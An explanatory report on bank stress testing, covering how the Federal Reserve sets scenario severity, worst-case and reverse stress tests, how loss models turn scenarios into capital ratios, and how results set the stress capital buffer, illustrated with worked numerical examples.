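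The scenario's horizon matters because some losses arrive late. A company that borrowed to buy an office building may keep paying interest until the loan falls due, and only then find that no bank will refinance it. The Congressional Oversight Panel worried that SCAP would miss such losses. A five-year test captures more of them, but it relies on guesses about what a bank will earn four or five years from now, and high projected profits can offset a lot of bad loans.

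### Judgment, and how much risk to accept

The guides have narrowed the Federal Reserve's choices but still leave it a lot of discretion. In 2026, for variables with ranges, it generally chose values about two-thirds of the way from the mildest to the most severe. It justified this by saying that share prices had been rising, BBB spreads were low, and its policy was to be conservative. A commenter objected that this did not explain how the Federal Reserve had assessed the risks or why it had chosen that point. The objection seems fair, since the same reasons could have justified a point halfway up the range or at the top.

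Regulators also choose between a predictable scenario and a topical one. Since 2013 the policy statement has allowed the Federal Reserve to add "salient risks", dangers that seem unusually high at the time, such as an overheated property market. In its reply to comments on the 2026 scenario, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that setting many variables at a similar level of severity gives less weight to such risks. This approach also makes the scenario change less from year to year. The trade-off is reasonable if the next crisis resembles a more severe version of an ordinary recession, but not if it starts somewhere that the guides don't cover.

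For SCAP, the Federal Reserve gave rough odds of 10% to 15% for the scenario. Its later policy doesn't state a probability and instead describes severity by comparison with past recessions. The policy comes closest to a probability when it uses percentiles in the market shock, but staff choose the percentile to suit the scenario's story.

When regulators choose how severe a scenario is, they also choose how much risk to accept. If the Federal Reserve raised the floor for peak unemployment from 10% to 12%, it would be asking banks to prepare for a rarer event without having to say how much rarer.

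An outsider can estimate the scenario's probability only very roughly. US unemployment has reached 10% in three episodes since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020, which might suggest odds of a few percent a year. But unemployment rises unusually fast in the 2026 scenario. It took ten quarters to go from 4.5% to 9.9% between 2007 and 2009, while the scenario has a slightly larger rise in seven. The fall in share prices is rarer still, and the chance of all these things happening together must be lower than that of any one of them. The chance of comparable losses also depends on the bank. A credit card lender suffers mainly from unemployment, so it could do about as badly in a recession that left share prices mostly unharmed. A securities firm would suffer similar damage only in a market collapse, which is much rarer. So although every bank faces the same scenario,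 some end up protected against rarer disasters than others.

The Federal Reserve could instead have fixed the scenario's probability and let its severity vary, for instance by using each year the recession that has a 5% chance of happening within two years. But unemployment is much less likely to reach 10% from 4% than from 7%, so the scenario would be milder in good times, when banks are making the loans that later go bad. The estimates would also depend on past data, as the Basel risk weights do. With the 10% floor, the Federal Reserve accepts less risk in a boom, when banks can raise capital most cheaply, than in a slump.

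## Methods for finding the worst plausible scenario

The Federal Reserve first writes a recession scenario, then works out what each bank would lose in it. A regulator could instead decide how unusual an event a bank should be able to survive, then search within that limit for the event that would cause that bank the largest loss. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) sets out a way to do this with standard risk models.

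### Plausibility as a distance

The search needs a measure of how far a scenario is from normal conditions. For a single variable, the number of standard deviations from its average will do. With several variables, it also matters whether they move together in the usual way. Unemployment often rises when share prices fall, so that pair is more plausible than a rise in both. Breuer and colleagues use a measure called the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this into account:

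D = √( (r − μ)′ S⁻¹ (r − μ) )

Here r lists the value of each variable in the scenario and μ lists their averages. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how closely the variables move together. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.6. The distance is 2.2 if both rise by two standard deviations, but 4.5 if one rises by two and the other falls by two. The Federal Reserve made a similar judgment without a formula when it cut the oil price shock in its 2026 test.

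The regulator then chooses a limit, k, and looks for the largest loss among all scenarios with a distance of k or less. A higher k gives a harsher and less plausible scenario. If the bank's losses change in proportion to each variable, the answer is simple:

worst loss = k × √( w′Sw )

The list w gives the bank's loss when each variable rises by one unit. The square root is the standard deviation of the bank's losses, so at k = 3 the worst loss is three standard deviations. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the chance of a larger loss is about 1 in 740, fairly close to the 1 in 1,000 per year used in the Basel formula. For proportional losses, a standard risk model would give the same figure without a search, but the search also identifies the scenario that causes the loss.

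Losses on real loans often aren't proportional to the size of the shock. Breuer and colleagues tried the method on a model of €1 million of one-year loans to 100 borrowers, in either euros or Swiss francs. They compared a 3% fall in GDP, which an analyst might pick by hand, with the worst scenario at the same distance (5.42).

| Bank's expected profit, in euros | Normal conditions | GDP falls by 3% | Worst scenario at the same distance |
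|---|---|---|---|
| Euro loans, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |
| Euro loans, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Franc loans, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Franc loans, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |

The hand-picked scenario came fairly close to the worst one for the euro loans but completely missed the danger in the franc loans. When the franc rises sharply, borrowers who earn euros owe much more in euro terms, and many default. The bank would lose nearly 10% of the amount lent, more than the 8% of regulatory capital backing the loans.

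The choice of k can matter as much as the search. For stronger borrowers with franc loans, the worst scenario within a distance of four was a fall in the franc, which cut profit by only about €2,100. Within a distance of six, the worst scenario was a rise in the franc, which caused a loss of €135,203, so a regulator who stopped at four would have thought these loans were safe.

Testing one variable at a time can also mislead. For euro loans to weaker borrowers, at a distance of six, the fall in GDP alone would cause 62% of the worst loss, and the rise in interest rates alone would cause 10%. The remaining 28% arises only when both happen together.

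### Two banks and one scenario

A simple model might have two variables, unemployment and interest rates, which are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations. For each standard deviation that unemployment rises, Bank A loses $3 billion and Bank B loses $1 billion. For each standard deviation that interest rates rise, A gains $1 billion and B loses $3 billion. With k = 3, each bank's worst loss is 3 × √(3² + 1²), or about $9.5 billion.

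| Scenario | Unemployment | Interest rates | Bank A's loss | Bank B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for A | +2.85 | −0.95 | $9.5 billion | 0 |
| Worst for the two combined | +2.68 | +1.34 | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Worst for B | +0.95 | +2.85 | 0 | $9.5 billion |

If the regulator uses only A's worst scenario, B passes without losing anything, although it could lose as much as A in a different scenario. A compromise scenario makes both banks lose money, but no single scenario within the limit makes both lose more than $6.7 billion. A common scenario lets a regulator compare banks by their losses in that scenario, but those losses may be very different from how much risk the banks take.

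Parlatore and Philippon (2022), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, treat this as a problem of learning. Their regulator doesn't know how exposed each bank is to different risks, and asks for losses in hypothetical scenarios to find out. In the two-bank example, one scenario gives the regulator one equation for each bank, with two unknowns. B's zero loss in the first row would also fit a bank with no risk, or one with ten times B's exposures. Adding a scenario in which only interest rates rise would let the regulator work out both exposures for each bank. Real banks have far more than two exposures, so the regulator has to choose which to learn about. In Parlatore and Philippon's account, the best choice depends partly on what the regulator could do with the answer.

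Breuer and colleagues' worst-case search requires the regulator to know these exposures already. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko instead propose spreading scenarios evenly over the plausible region to reduce "blind spots".

### The link to the worst-case rule

A regulator could require a bank to have enough capital for every scenario within distance k of normal conditions. If k is zero, the bank needs only enough capital for normal conditions. As k grows, the requirement approaches the pure worst-case rule.

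The decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this kind of rule a formal basis in 1989. In their theory, a person who doesn't trust any single probability distribution considers a set of them, works out the expected result of each option under each distribution, and picks the option whose lowest expected result is highest. If the set contains only one distribution, the person simply picks the option with the highest expected result, and if it contains every possible distribution, the person follows the worst-case rule. A worst-case search lies in between. Its set contains one distribution for each scenario within the limit, and each distribution treats its scenario as certain to happen.

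The boundary of this set can be wrong because S is estimated from past data. If interest rates fell in most past recessions, the estimated correlation between unemployment and interest rates might be −0.5, and Bank B's worst loss at k = 3 would be $7.9 billion. If the next downturn came with high inflation and the true correlation was +0.5, the worst loss would be $10.8 billion. A regulator could test both correlations and use the larger loss, which would be Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a bigger set. The regulator would still have to decide which correlations to include.

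Breuer and colleagues write that their method ensures that "no harmful scenarios are missed", but this is true only of scenarios their model can represent. The model had four economic variables (GDP, two interest rates and an exchange rate), so the search could not have found a cyberattack or a war.

### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, a bank or regulator fixes the size of the loss and looks for events that could cause it. In the two-bank example, the most plausible way for either bank to lose $6 billion is 1.9 standard deviations from normal. A bank is more fragile when this distance is shorter. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) uses the same idea to grade a set of scenarios. The compromise scenario makes Bank B lose $6.7 billion at a distance of 3, but a more plausible scenario, at a distance of only 2.1, could cause the same loss, so the compromise scenario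 is a poor match for B's risks.

Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, apply the method to a bank's CET1 capital ratio. They look for the most probable mix of geopolitical and economic shocks that would push the ratio below a threshold, and for other mixes that are almost as probable. They offer this as a model for the European Central Bank's (ECB) 2026 exercise, in which the ratio had to fall by three percentage points. But their formula sets the threshold at 97% of the starting ratio, which is a fall of only 0.45 points for a bank that starts at 15%.

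In the ECB's exercise, each of 110 banks had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points, without assuming any new government support. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), which reports the final results, explains the choice of target by reference to past losses. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, in years when an EU country's banks lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

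Most banks started from events such as military conflicts, supply chain disruptions or sanctions, and about a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined a recession with inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others, and a single common scenario could not have covered both. Capital fell mainly because of bad loans or lower interest income.

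Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose three points. ECB Banking Supervision says that a bank needing an implausibly large shock may have little risk, or its models may not respond enough to the scenario. The size of the shock alone can't distinguish between these explanations. There were signs of weak models at some banks. At a few, loan losses moved in an unexpected direction, and several projected hardly any strain on their access to cash despite the large fall in capital.

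Some 59% of the banks said they would respond by suspending or cutting dividends, and 40% by selling loans or other assets. The ECB thought most of these plans looked reasonable on their own, but that some would work less well if many banks tried them at once. A bank planning alone could easily miss this problem.

The results do not directly determine capital requirements, although the ECB may consider weaknesses in a bank's risk management when it sets that bank's individual requirement. Schuermann, a former New York Fed official, supports this approach in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), calling reverse tests valuable for risk management but less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs. Each bank picked its own scenario and used its own models, and banks would have had a reason to submit far-fetched scenarios if their capital requirements had depended on the results.

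### Exploratory scenarios

Regulators can also write extra scenarios that carry no capital requirements. The Bank of England introduced exploratory scenarios in 2015 and publishes the results only for the banks as a group. Feldberg (2024), a former Federal Reserve analyst, told Congress that the Bank had paused its main test that year to run several scenarios using its own staff, along with a wider exercise that included nonbanks. The ECB was examining the effects of a cyberattack.

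Barr (2023) argued in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* that exploratory scenarios would improve the Federal Reserve's understanding of risk, and the Federal Reserve published its first ones in 2024. They have since included a recession with high inflation and the failure of large nonbank trading partners. The Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2025) covered risks from nonbank financial institutions, such as hedge funds and private lenders. MFA's *2025 Fed Stress Test*, a summary by a hedge fund trade group, reports that banks lost about 7% on their lending to nonbanks in one scenario. In the other, hedge funds caused $8 billion of bank losses, compared with $17 billion from the banks' own trading desks. MFA concludes that hedge funds and private credit are not a systemic risk, though two scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

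Schuermann argues that regulators are reluctant to try unfamiliar scenarios when the results determine how much capital banks must hold, and that exploratory scenarios free them to experiment. But a bank that does badly in an exploratory scenario does not have to raise capital.

### Setting capital with several scenarios

In *Stressing the Stress Tests*, Sarin and Schuermann (2025) propose using three to five scenarios and basing each bank's capital requirement on the average of its two worst results. They wrote after rising interest rates had brought down Silicon Valley Bank, when the Federal Reserve's single scenario had rates falling.

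For the three scenarios in the two-bank table, this method gives both banks a loss of $8.1 billion, the average of 9.5 and 6.7. With only the first scenario, A's loss would be $9.5 billion and B's would be zero. The average is a little below each bank's worst loss, but it makes the bank's requirement depend less on the details of any one scenario. With the Federal Reserve's new pair of market shocks, by contrast, only the larger loss counts.

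A few scenarios can cover a lot if they differ enough from each other. Arora, Gao and Tompaidis searched 2,828 days of market history for four that would expose different weaknesses. They then tested the four on 1,000 simulated portfolios, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Feds Can Bank on Better Stress Tests*. The set included a portfolio's worst day about 40% of the time, and it captured heavier losses than the scenarios of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US markets regulator. Famous crashes may be redundant because they strain banks in much the same way. However, the researchers tested trading positions against past days, and a bank's loans may behave differently.

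One objection to using more scenarios is that they raise capital requirements. Adding a scenario can raise the average of a bank's two worst results but never lower it. In the two-bank example, going from one scenario to three raises the combined loss from $9.5 billion to $16.2 billion. The regulator could keep the total unchanged by making all three scenarios about 40% milder, but A's requirement would then cover only half of its worst loss.

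Large banks already object to the global market shock. Covas (2024), of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, told Congress that the shock significantly raises the capital needed for trading. He called it implausibly severe because it assumes that banks cannot hedge or sell their positions for unrealistically long periods. The institute's members would benefit from lower requirements, but regulators would still have to decide how much severity to add to every new scenario.

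More scenarios also take more staff time at both the banks and the regulator. Schuermann accepts this and would make up for it with simpler models, less detail and less documentation. He argues that current models are so complicated that they give a false sense of precision anyway.

Barr would avoid the pressure on capital by separating capital requirements from the tests. The Federal Reserve would set the stress capital buffer by a fixed rule, at a level that kept total capital about the same, and could then run as many scenarios as it found useful. Barr acknowledges that fixed requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and he would let the Federal Reserve set individual requirements in exceptional circumstances.

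## How a scenario is turned into losses and capital ratios

A scenario specifies unemployment, house prices and interest rates, but a bank's losses depend on whether particular borrowers repay. To estimate those losses, the Federal Reserve collects detailed data on each bank's loans and runs the data through more than a dozen loss models. It then combines the results with the bank's revenue, other losses and taxes to calculate the bank's capital in each quarter. Credit cards are a good place to start because they caused the largest losses in the 2026 test and have one of the simpler models.

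### From unemployment to a loss on a credit card

For most types of loan, the Federal Reserve multiplies three estimates in each quarter:

loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability of default and LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, as in the Basel formula. EAD, or exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) explains how staff estimate all three.

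Suppose a customer owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. People often borrow more before they stop paying, so the EAD is the current balance plus a fraction of the limit. If the fraction is 20%, the EAD is $6,000. The LGD for cards is a fixed percentage based on past losses and recoveries, say 90%. The PD depends on the customer's credit score, balance and payment record, and on unemployment in the customer's state. If the PD is 1% a quarter in normal times and 3% in the scenario, the projected quarterly loss rises from $54 to $162 (0.03 × 0.9 × $6,000).

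This is still an average, but only over what could happen to the customer in a severe recession, so it is much higher than the expected loss the bank covers through its interest rates.

Projected credit card losses depend heavily on borrowers' credit scores. Using the 2024 scenario, the Federal Reserve's model projected losses of 44.3% on card balances owed by customers with scores under 650, and 5.7% for customers with scores of 750 or more. In the 2026 test, projected card loss rates ranged from 9.5% at American Express to 22.7% at Goldman Sachs.

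The scenario gives only a national path for unemployment and house prices, so staff estimate state and county paths from past data. If house prices in one state have usually moved more than the national index, they fall further there in the test, and banks that lend mainly in that state lose more. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Changes to the Stress Test Modeling Framework* treats these regional differences as an inconsistency between banks. But housing busts hit some states harder than others, so part of the difference in losses may reflect real risk.

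### Loans with collateral

A card lender has nothing to sell when a customer defaults, while a property lender can sell the building. For commercial property, the model sets

LGD = max(1 − V/C, 0)

where V is what the property would fetch at the time of default and C is the amount the bank has committed to lend. Consider a $10 million loan on an office building worth $14 million. If buildings sell at a 20% discount when the borrower is in distress, the bank would get $11.2 million in normal times and lose nothing. After the 39% fall in prices in the 2026 scenario, it would get only $6.8 million, so the LGD is 32%. The first 11% of the price fall costs the bank nothing, and everything after that comes out of its capital.

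The economy also affects the probability of default (PD). The model raises the PD for loans close to maturity when the building's income is less than 1.2 times the debt payments, because the owner may struggle to refinance. Critics of the 2009 test worried about losses that arrive late, including those from failed refinancing.

For loans to companies, the LGD rises with the PD, because lenders tend to recover less when many borrowers are failing. Companies may also draw on unused credit lines before they default, so the model adds an estimate of these draws to the EAD.

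The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives the losses for all 32 banks over nine quarters. The last column shows the two-year loss rates that regulators projected in SCAP, the 2009 test.

| | Projected loss, 2026 test | Loss rate, 2026 test | Loss rate, SCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $203 billion | 17.1% | 22.5% |
| Business loans | $158 billion | 9.0% | 6.1% |
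| Commercial real estate | $77 billion | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| First mortgages | $23 billion | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | $5 billion | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Other consumer loans | $54 billion | 7.3% | – |
| Other loans | $105 billion | 3.8% | – |
| All loans | $625 billion | 6.9% | 9.1% |

The rest of the $708 billion consisted of $37 billion on trading and failed counterparties, $7 billion on securities, and $39 billion on other items, such as loans that banks carry at market value.

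The loss rate on first mortgages was about one-sixth as high in the 2026 scenario as in the 2009 one, even though house prices fell slightly more, by 30% compared with a little over 27%. The borrowers are different. Nearly two-thirds of the mortgages in the data behind the 2025 methodology went to people with credit scores of at least 740 who had borrowed no more than 80% of the home's value. Many owners have also gained from years of rising prices, so they would still owe less than the house is worth after a 30% fall. The same shock can produce very different losses depending on how banks have been lending, which is a reason to use loan-level data instead of applying the loss rates of the last crisis.

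### From losses to the lowest capital ratio

Loan losses reduce capital through provisions. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* explains that a bank's provisions in each quarter must cover that quarter's losses, plus any increase in the reserve it needs for losses in the following four quarters. Losses therefore reduce capital before they happen. (US accounting rules require reserves for losses expected over a loan's whole life.) The test measures capital over nine quarters, but the scenario lasts 13 because the reserve at the end of the ninth quarter depends on losses in the next four.

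Federal Reserve staff use the scenario and the bank's recent results to project its pre-provision net revenue, which is interest and fee income minus running costs. They then subtract provisions, trading losses and other losses, and apply a 21% tax rate. A bank with a loss gets a tax benefit, but the rules may limit how much of that benefit counts as capital.

The table shows a hypothetical bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 12%. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the tax benefit counts in full.

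| Quarter | Revenue before provisions | Provisions | Trading loss | Profit after tax | CET1 ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.95 | 11.1% |
| 2 to 4, each | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.32 | 10.1% |
| 5 to 9, each | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.32 | 11.7% |

Over the nine quarters, the bank loses about $0.3 billion after tax. But most of its losses come in the first year, and by the end of the fourth quarter its capital ratio has fallen by 1.9 percentage points, to its lowest level. The test result depends on the lowest ratio because a bank that would be healthy after nine quarters could still fail, or stop lending, after four.

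The 2026 results followed the same pattern. The 32 banks earned $719 billion before provisions, and their provisions and other losses totaled $718 billion, so they roughly broke even. Their combined CET1 ratio started at 12.8%, dropped to 11.5% in the first quarter, reached its low of 11.2% in the fourth and ended at 12.7%. The 1.6-point fall from the start to the low corresponds to roughly $200 billion of capital. Trading losses, which mostly come in the first quarter, were only about 0.3% of risk-weighted assets.

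Revenue can affect a bank's capital ratio as much as losses do. Synchrony, which specializes in store credit cards, had the highest loan loss rate of any bank in the test, at 20.7%. Its CET1 ratio fell by only 0.1 percentage points, because it earned $25.5 billion before provisions and needed $16.7 billion of provisions. Capital One, another big card lender, earned $64.8 billion but needed $78.3 billion, and its ratio fell by 3.3 points. The US arm of Deutsche Bank had modest loan losses, but its running costs exceeded its income, and its ratio fell by 8.2 points. An error in a revenue model could therefore change a bank's result as much as an error in a loss model.

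The $708 billion excludes $211 billion of projected losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events, which the Federal Reserve counts as running costs. The Federal Reserve also assumes that banks pay no dividends on common stock, buy back no shares and issue no new ones, though the capital requirement later makes an allowance for dividends.

### Why the fall was so small in 2026

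In the seven tests from 2020 to 2026, the combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.1, 2.4, 2.7, 2.5, 2.8, 1.8 and 1.6 points, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026). The latest fall is the smallest, even though the banks had more loans to lose money on and the scenario was harsher than the 2025 one for corporate bonds, shares and commercial property. (It was milder for house prices and GDP.)

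The Federal Reserve (2026) breaks down the change from the previous year:

| | Effect on the CET1 ratio, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fall in the 2025 test | −1.8 |
| Higher provisions for loan losses | −0.2 |
| Smaller gains on bonds | −0.2 |
| Higher net interest income | +0.5 |
| Other | +0.1 |
| Fall in the 2026 test | −1.6 |

Without the extra interest income, the fall would have been 2.1 points. The Federal Reserve gives two reasons for that income. Banks earned more in 2025, largely because they made more loans, and the Fed's models carry strong recent income forward into the recession. Interest rates also stayed higher than in the 2025 scenario, with the 10-year Treasury yield falling to 2.3% instead of 1.0%.

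The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the rise in projected revenue before provisions to the higher rates alone. It reports that this revenue rose from 1.9% of assets in the 2024 test to 2.3% in 2025 and 3.0% in 2026. On assets of about $24 trillion, the increase since 2024 is around $260 billion, more than a third of all the losses in the 2026 test. But the Federal Reserve's account suggests that lending growth was also important, and it doesn't say how much of the increase came from each. The 2025 and 2026 tests also covered different groups of banks, 22 and 32 respectively, because smaller banks take part only every other year.

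New modeling explains little of the change. The Federal Reserve kept most of its 2025 models while it considered public comments, according to its *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). One exception was a lower assumed loss on defaulted loans that banks carry at market value.

Card loss rates hardly changed, at 17.6% in 2024, 16.9% in 2025 and 17.1% in 2026, although the fall in GDP shrank from 8.5% to 4.6%. One explanation is that the card model's main economic variable is unemployment, which peaks at 10% in all three scenarios, and that GDP doesn't directly affect card losses. This is simpler than The Asian Banker's explanation, which attributes the stable rates to the nature of unsecured lending.

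### Income from high rates and losses on bonds

The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the test makes banks look stronger than they are, because it counts the income that high interest rates bring but only some of the losses they cause on bonds. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a ten-year bond that pays 2% a year. If the market rate then rises to 4%, new bonds pay twice as much and the old one is worth only about $84. The test counts the extra income the bank earns on new loans, but whether the $16 loss reduces the bank's capital depends on how the bank classifies the bond and what kind of bank it is.

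If the bank says it will hold the bond to maturity, the loss does not reduce its capital. If it classifies the bond as available for sale, the loss reduces capital at the very largest and most international banks, but most others can leave it out of their capital. Of the 32 banks in the 2026 test, only nine were in the categories that must count these losses. One of the others was Charles Schwab, whose CET1 ratio rose in the test.

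The criticism is right about the gap, but the test does record a cost of higher rates, which is less than half the size of the benefit. The banks that count losses on available-for-sale bonds began the test with $77 billion of those losses already deducted from capital. Rates then fell in the scenario, so the bonds recovered more than half of their lost value. The recovery was smaller than in 2025 because rates fell less, which accounts for the 0.2-point cost in the breakdown above.

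A bank that can hold a bond to maturity will get its $100 back, so ignoring the loss isn't always a mistake, but it becomes one when depositors leave and the bank has to sell. Suppose a bank with $12 billion of CET1 needs $20 billion in cash to repay depositors. If it raises the cash by selling bonds now worth 84 cents on the dollar, those bonds will have cost it nearly $24 billion. The pre-tax loss of about $3.8 billion would wipe out almost a third of its CET1 in a few days, even if no borrower defaulted.

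### Whose models to use

The Federal Reserve's test uses the regulator's own models (top-down), while the European Banking Authority's uses the banks' models (bottom-up). A bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does and can model unusual products that a standard model handles badly, but it also has a reason to prefer low loss estimates.

There is evidence that this affects the results. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared projected loan losses in the 2014 and 2016 European tests and separated the effect of the new scenario from that of changes in banks' models. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also had the model changes that reduced losses most. The explanation may be innocent, since a bank with a surprisingly bad result might be the first to look for errors in its model. However, a bank with a surprisingly good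 result has no similar reason to look, even though its model has just as many errors.

Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar bias outside stress tests. They studied large loans that several US banks had made jointly, where each bank had to estimate the same borrower's probability of default. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. Supervisors can correct some of this by comparing banks, but that won't reveal a bias that all the banks share.

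Top-down models avoid this conflict of interest and treat the same loan the same way at every bank, but they can miss real differences between banks. In September 2025, the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's requirement after the bank challenged its result. The Fed then changed two of its models for the 2026 test to match that decision. A year later, it asked for comments on a new model of fee and other noninterest income that would better reflect how different kinds of banks earn money. Banks are also much more likely to report errors that raise their requirements than errors that lower them. So top-down models can drift towards lower losses too, though more slowly and with the regulator deciding on each change.

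### What the models leave out

The Federal Reserve assumes that each bank's assets stay about the same size throughout the recession. This static balance sheet assumption makes the test stricter in one respect because, as in SCAP, banks can't pass by shrinking. The invented bank above fell to a ratio of 10.1%. If it could plan to cut its risk-weighted assets from $100 billion to $85 billion, its ratio would be 11.9% and it would seem almost unharmed, but its customers would have lost $15 billion of credit.

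The same assumption makes the test more lenient by ignoring how banks affect the economy. Real banks would cut lending and deepen the recession, but in the test the path of unemployment is the same whether banks lose $100 billion or $1 trillion. Balance sheets can also grow in a downturn, when companies that are still healthy draw on their credit lines to build up cash. The models include extra borrowing by customers who default, but not the growth in a bank's balance sheet when other customers borrow more.

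The test also leaves out depositor runs. The models project changes in the interest banks pay on deposits, but the test measures capital, not whether a bank could raise $20 billion within days. Other rules require large banks to keep cash and assets they can sell quickly. Treating the two separately is a problem because a shortage of cash can become a shortage of capital, as in the bond example.

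The models also omit most of the ways in which banks harm each other. The scenario sets market prices, and they don't fall further even if many banks would be selling the same bonds. As a limited exception, the test includes the failure of each trading bank's most damaging counterparty, but it doesn't follow the resulting losses to the bank's own creditors.

The Bank of England tried to include some of these reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it ran in 2023 and 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank asked them what they would do in a sudden market shock lasting ten business days, with sharp rises in government bond yields and the default of a hedge fund. It then worked out how their combined actions would affect markets and presented the results to them in a second round.

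In its final report, published in November 2024, the Bank found that firms' plans were incompatible. Falling prices forced many nonbanks to find cash for margin calls, which are demands for extra security on loans and derivatives. Some expected to borrow the cash from banks against government bonds, but the banks were not willing to lend as much as the nonbanks hoped. In the market for sterling corporate bonds, sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading could have seized up. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had built larger cash reserves since a wave of forced selling in 2022.

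A test of banks alone would have missed the disagreement over lending. A bank can sensibly protect itself in a crisis by refusing to lend more, and this would not worsen its own result. The problem appears only when someone asks the pension fund or hedge fund where it expects to get the money. But this kind of exercise relies on firms to predict their own behavior in a panic, and the Bank did not use it to set a capital requirement for any of them.

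## How a test result becomes a capital requirement

The annual tests that followed SCAP came with no promise of Treasury money, so the Federal Reserve acted on bad results by limiting what banks could pay their shareholders. A profitable bank can build up capital by keeping its earnings, without selling new shares.

Tarullo recalls that Federal Reserve staff disagreed about publishing each bank's results without public money in reserve. Some feared a run on any bank that did badly. Others replied that such a bank could cut its payouts, and that the scenario was unlikely to happen. The second group turned out to be right, although the share prices of banks that failed the test sometimes fell.

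### Objections to capital plans

From 2011, each large bank had to send the Federal Reserve an annual plan for its dividends and share buybacks (purchases of its own shares). Federal Reserve staff subtracted the projected losses and the planned payouts from the bank's capital. If any capital ratio fell below its minimum in any quarter of the scenario, the Federal Reserve normally objected, and the bank had to submit a new plan with smaller payouts.

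The Federal Reserve could also object to the quality of a bank's planning. During SCAP, regulators had found that many of the largest banks needed days to add up how much a single trading partner owed them. A bank that knew so little about its own risks could pass the test and still do badly in a different scenario. After such an objection, the bank could not buy back shares or raise its dividend until it fixed the problems.

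Both kinds of objection occurred in 2014. Zions, a regional bank based in Utah, failed the quantitative test because its common equity fell below the 5% minimum then in force. Citigroup passed that test, but the Federal Reserve objected because it doubted that the bank could project losses in important parts of its global business or design scenarios that covered all its risks. Citigroup had wanted to buy back $6.4 billion of shares and raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents, but it had to keep the dividend at 1 cent.

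Banks complained that the Federal Reserve's objections to their capital planning were subjective. The Fed stopped making these objections for most banks in 2019 and later removed them from its rules, on the grounds that every bank had by then passed the required number of reviews. Examiners still assess capital planning, but as part of ordinary supervision.

### The stress capital buffer

In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced its objections on the numbers with a formula. Banks already had to keep a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets above the minimum. Under the Federal Reserve (2020) rule, the test results determine the size of that buffer:

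stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall in CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

The Federal Reserve's *Additional Bank-Specific Results* for 2026 show the CET1 ratio of Ally Financial, the car lender formerly called GMAC, falling from 10.2% to 7.8%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Dividends are added to that drop as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If Ally planned to pay $370 million in dividends over the next year, that would be 0.24% of its $152.8 billion in risk-weighted assets, so its buffer would be about 2.6%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a total requirement of 7.1%. If Ally had exactly that much capital when the scenario began, it could take the losses, pay a year of dividends and still have 4.5% left.

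Ally can let its ratio fall below 7.1%, but the capital rule then limits how much it can spend on dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The limit tightens with each 25% of the buffer that Ally uses up.

| Ally's CET1 ratio | Most it could pay out, as a share of recent profits |
|---|---|
| Above 7.1% | No limit from the buffer |
| 6.45% to 7.1% | 60% |
| 5.8% to 6.45% | 40% |
| 5.15% to 5.8% | 20% |
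| Below 5.15% | Nothing |

A bank can draw on its buffer in a recession and keep lending, as long as its shareholders accept smaller payouts. In practice, banks try to avoid the payout limits by holding capital above the requirement.

A bank sees its preliminary buffer before it has to finalize its planned dividends. If Ally cut its planned dividends by about $150 million, its buffer would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Ally could also ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider the result, as Morgan Stanley did in 2025.

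Because of the 2.5% floor, many banks' results have no effect on their requirements. Of the 33 banks on the Federal Reserve's June 2026 list, 14 had a buffer of exactly 2.5%. Two were new to the test and had not yet received a buffer based on it. For the other 12, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, the formula gave no more than the fixed buffer it had replaced.

### Did the new formula lower requirements?

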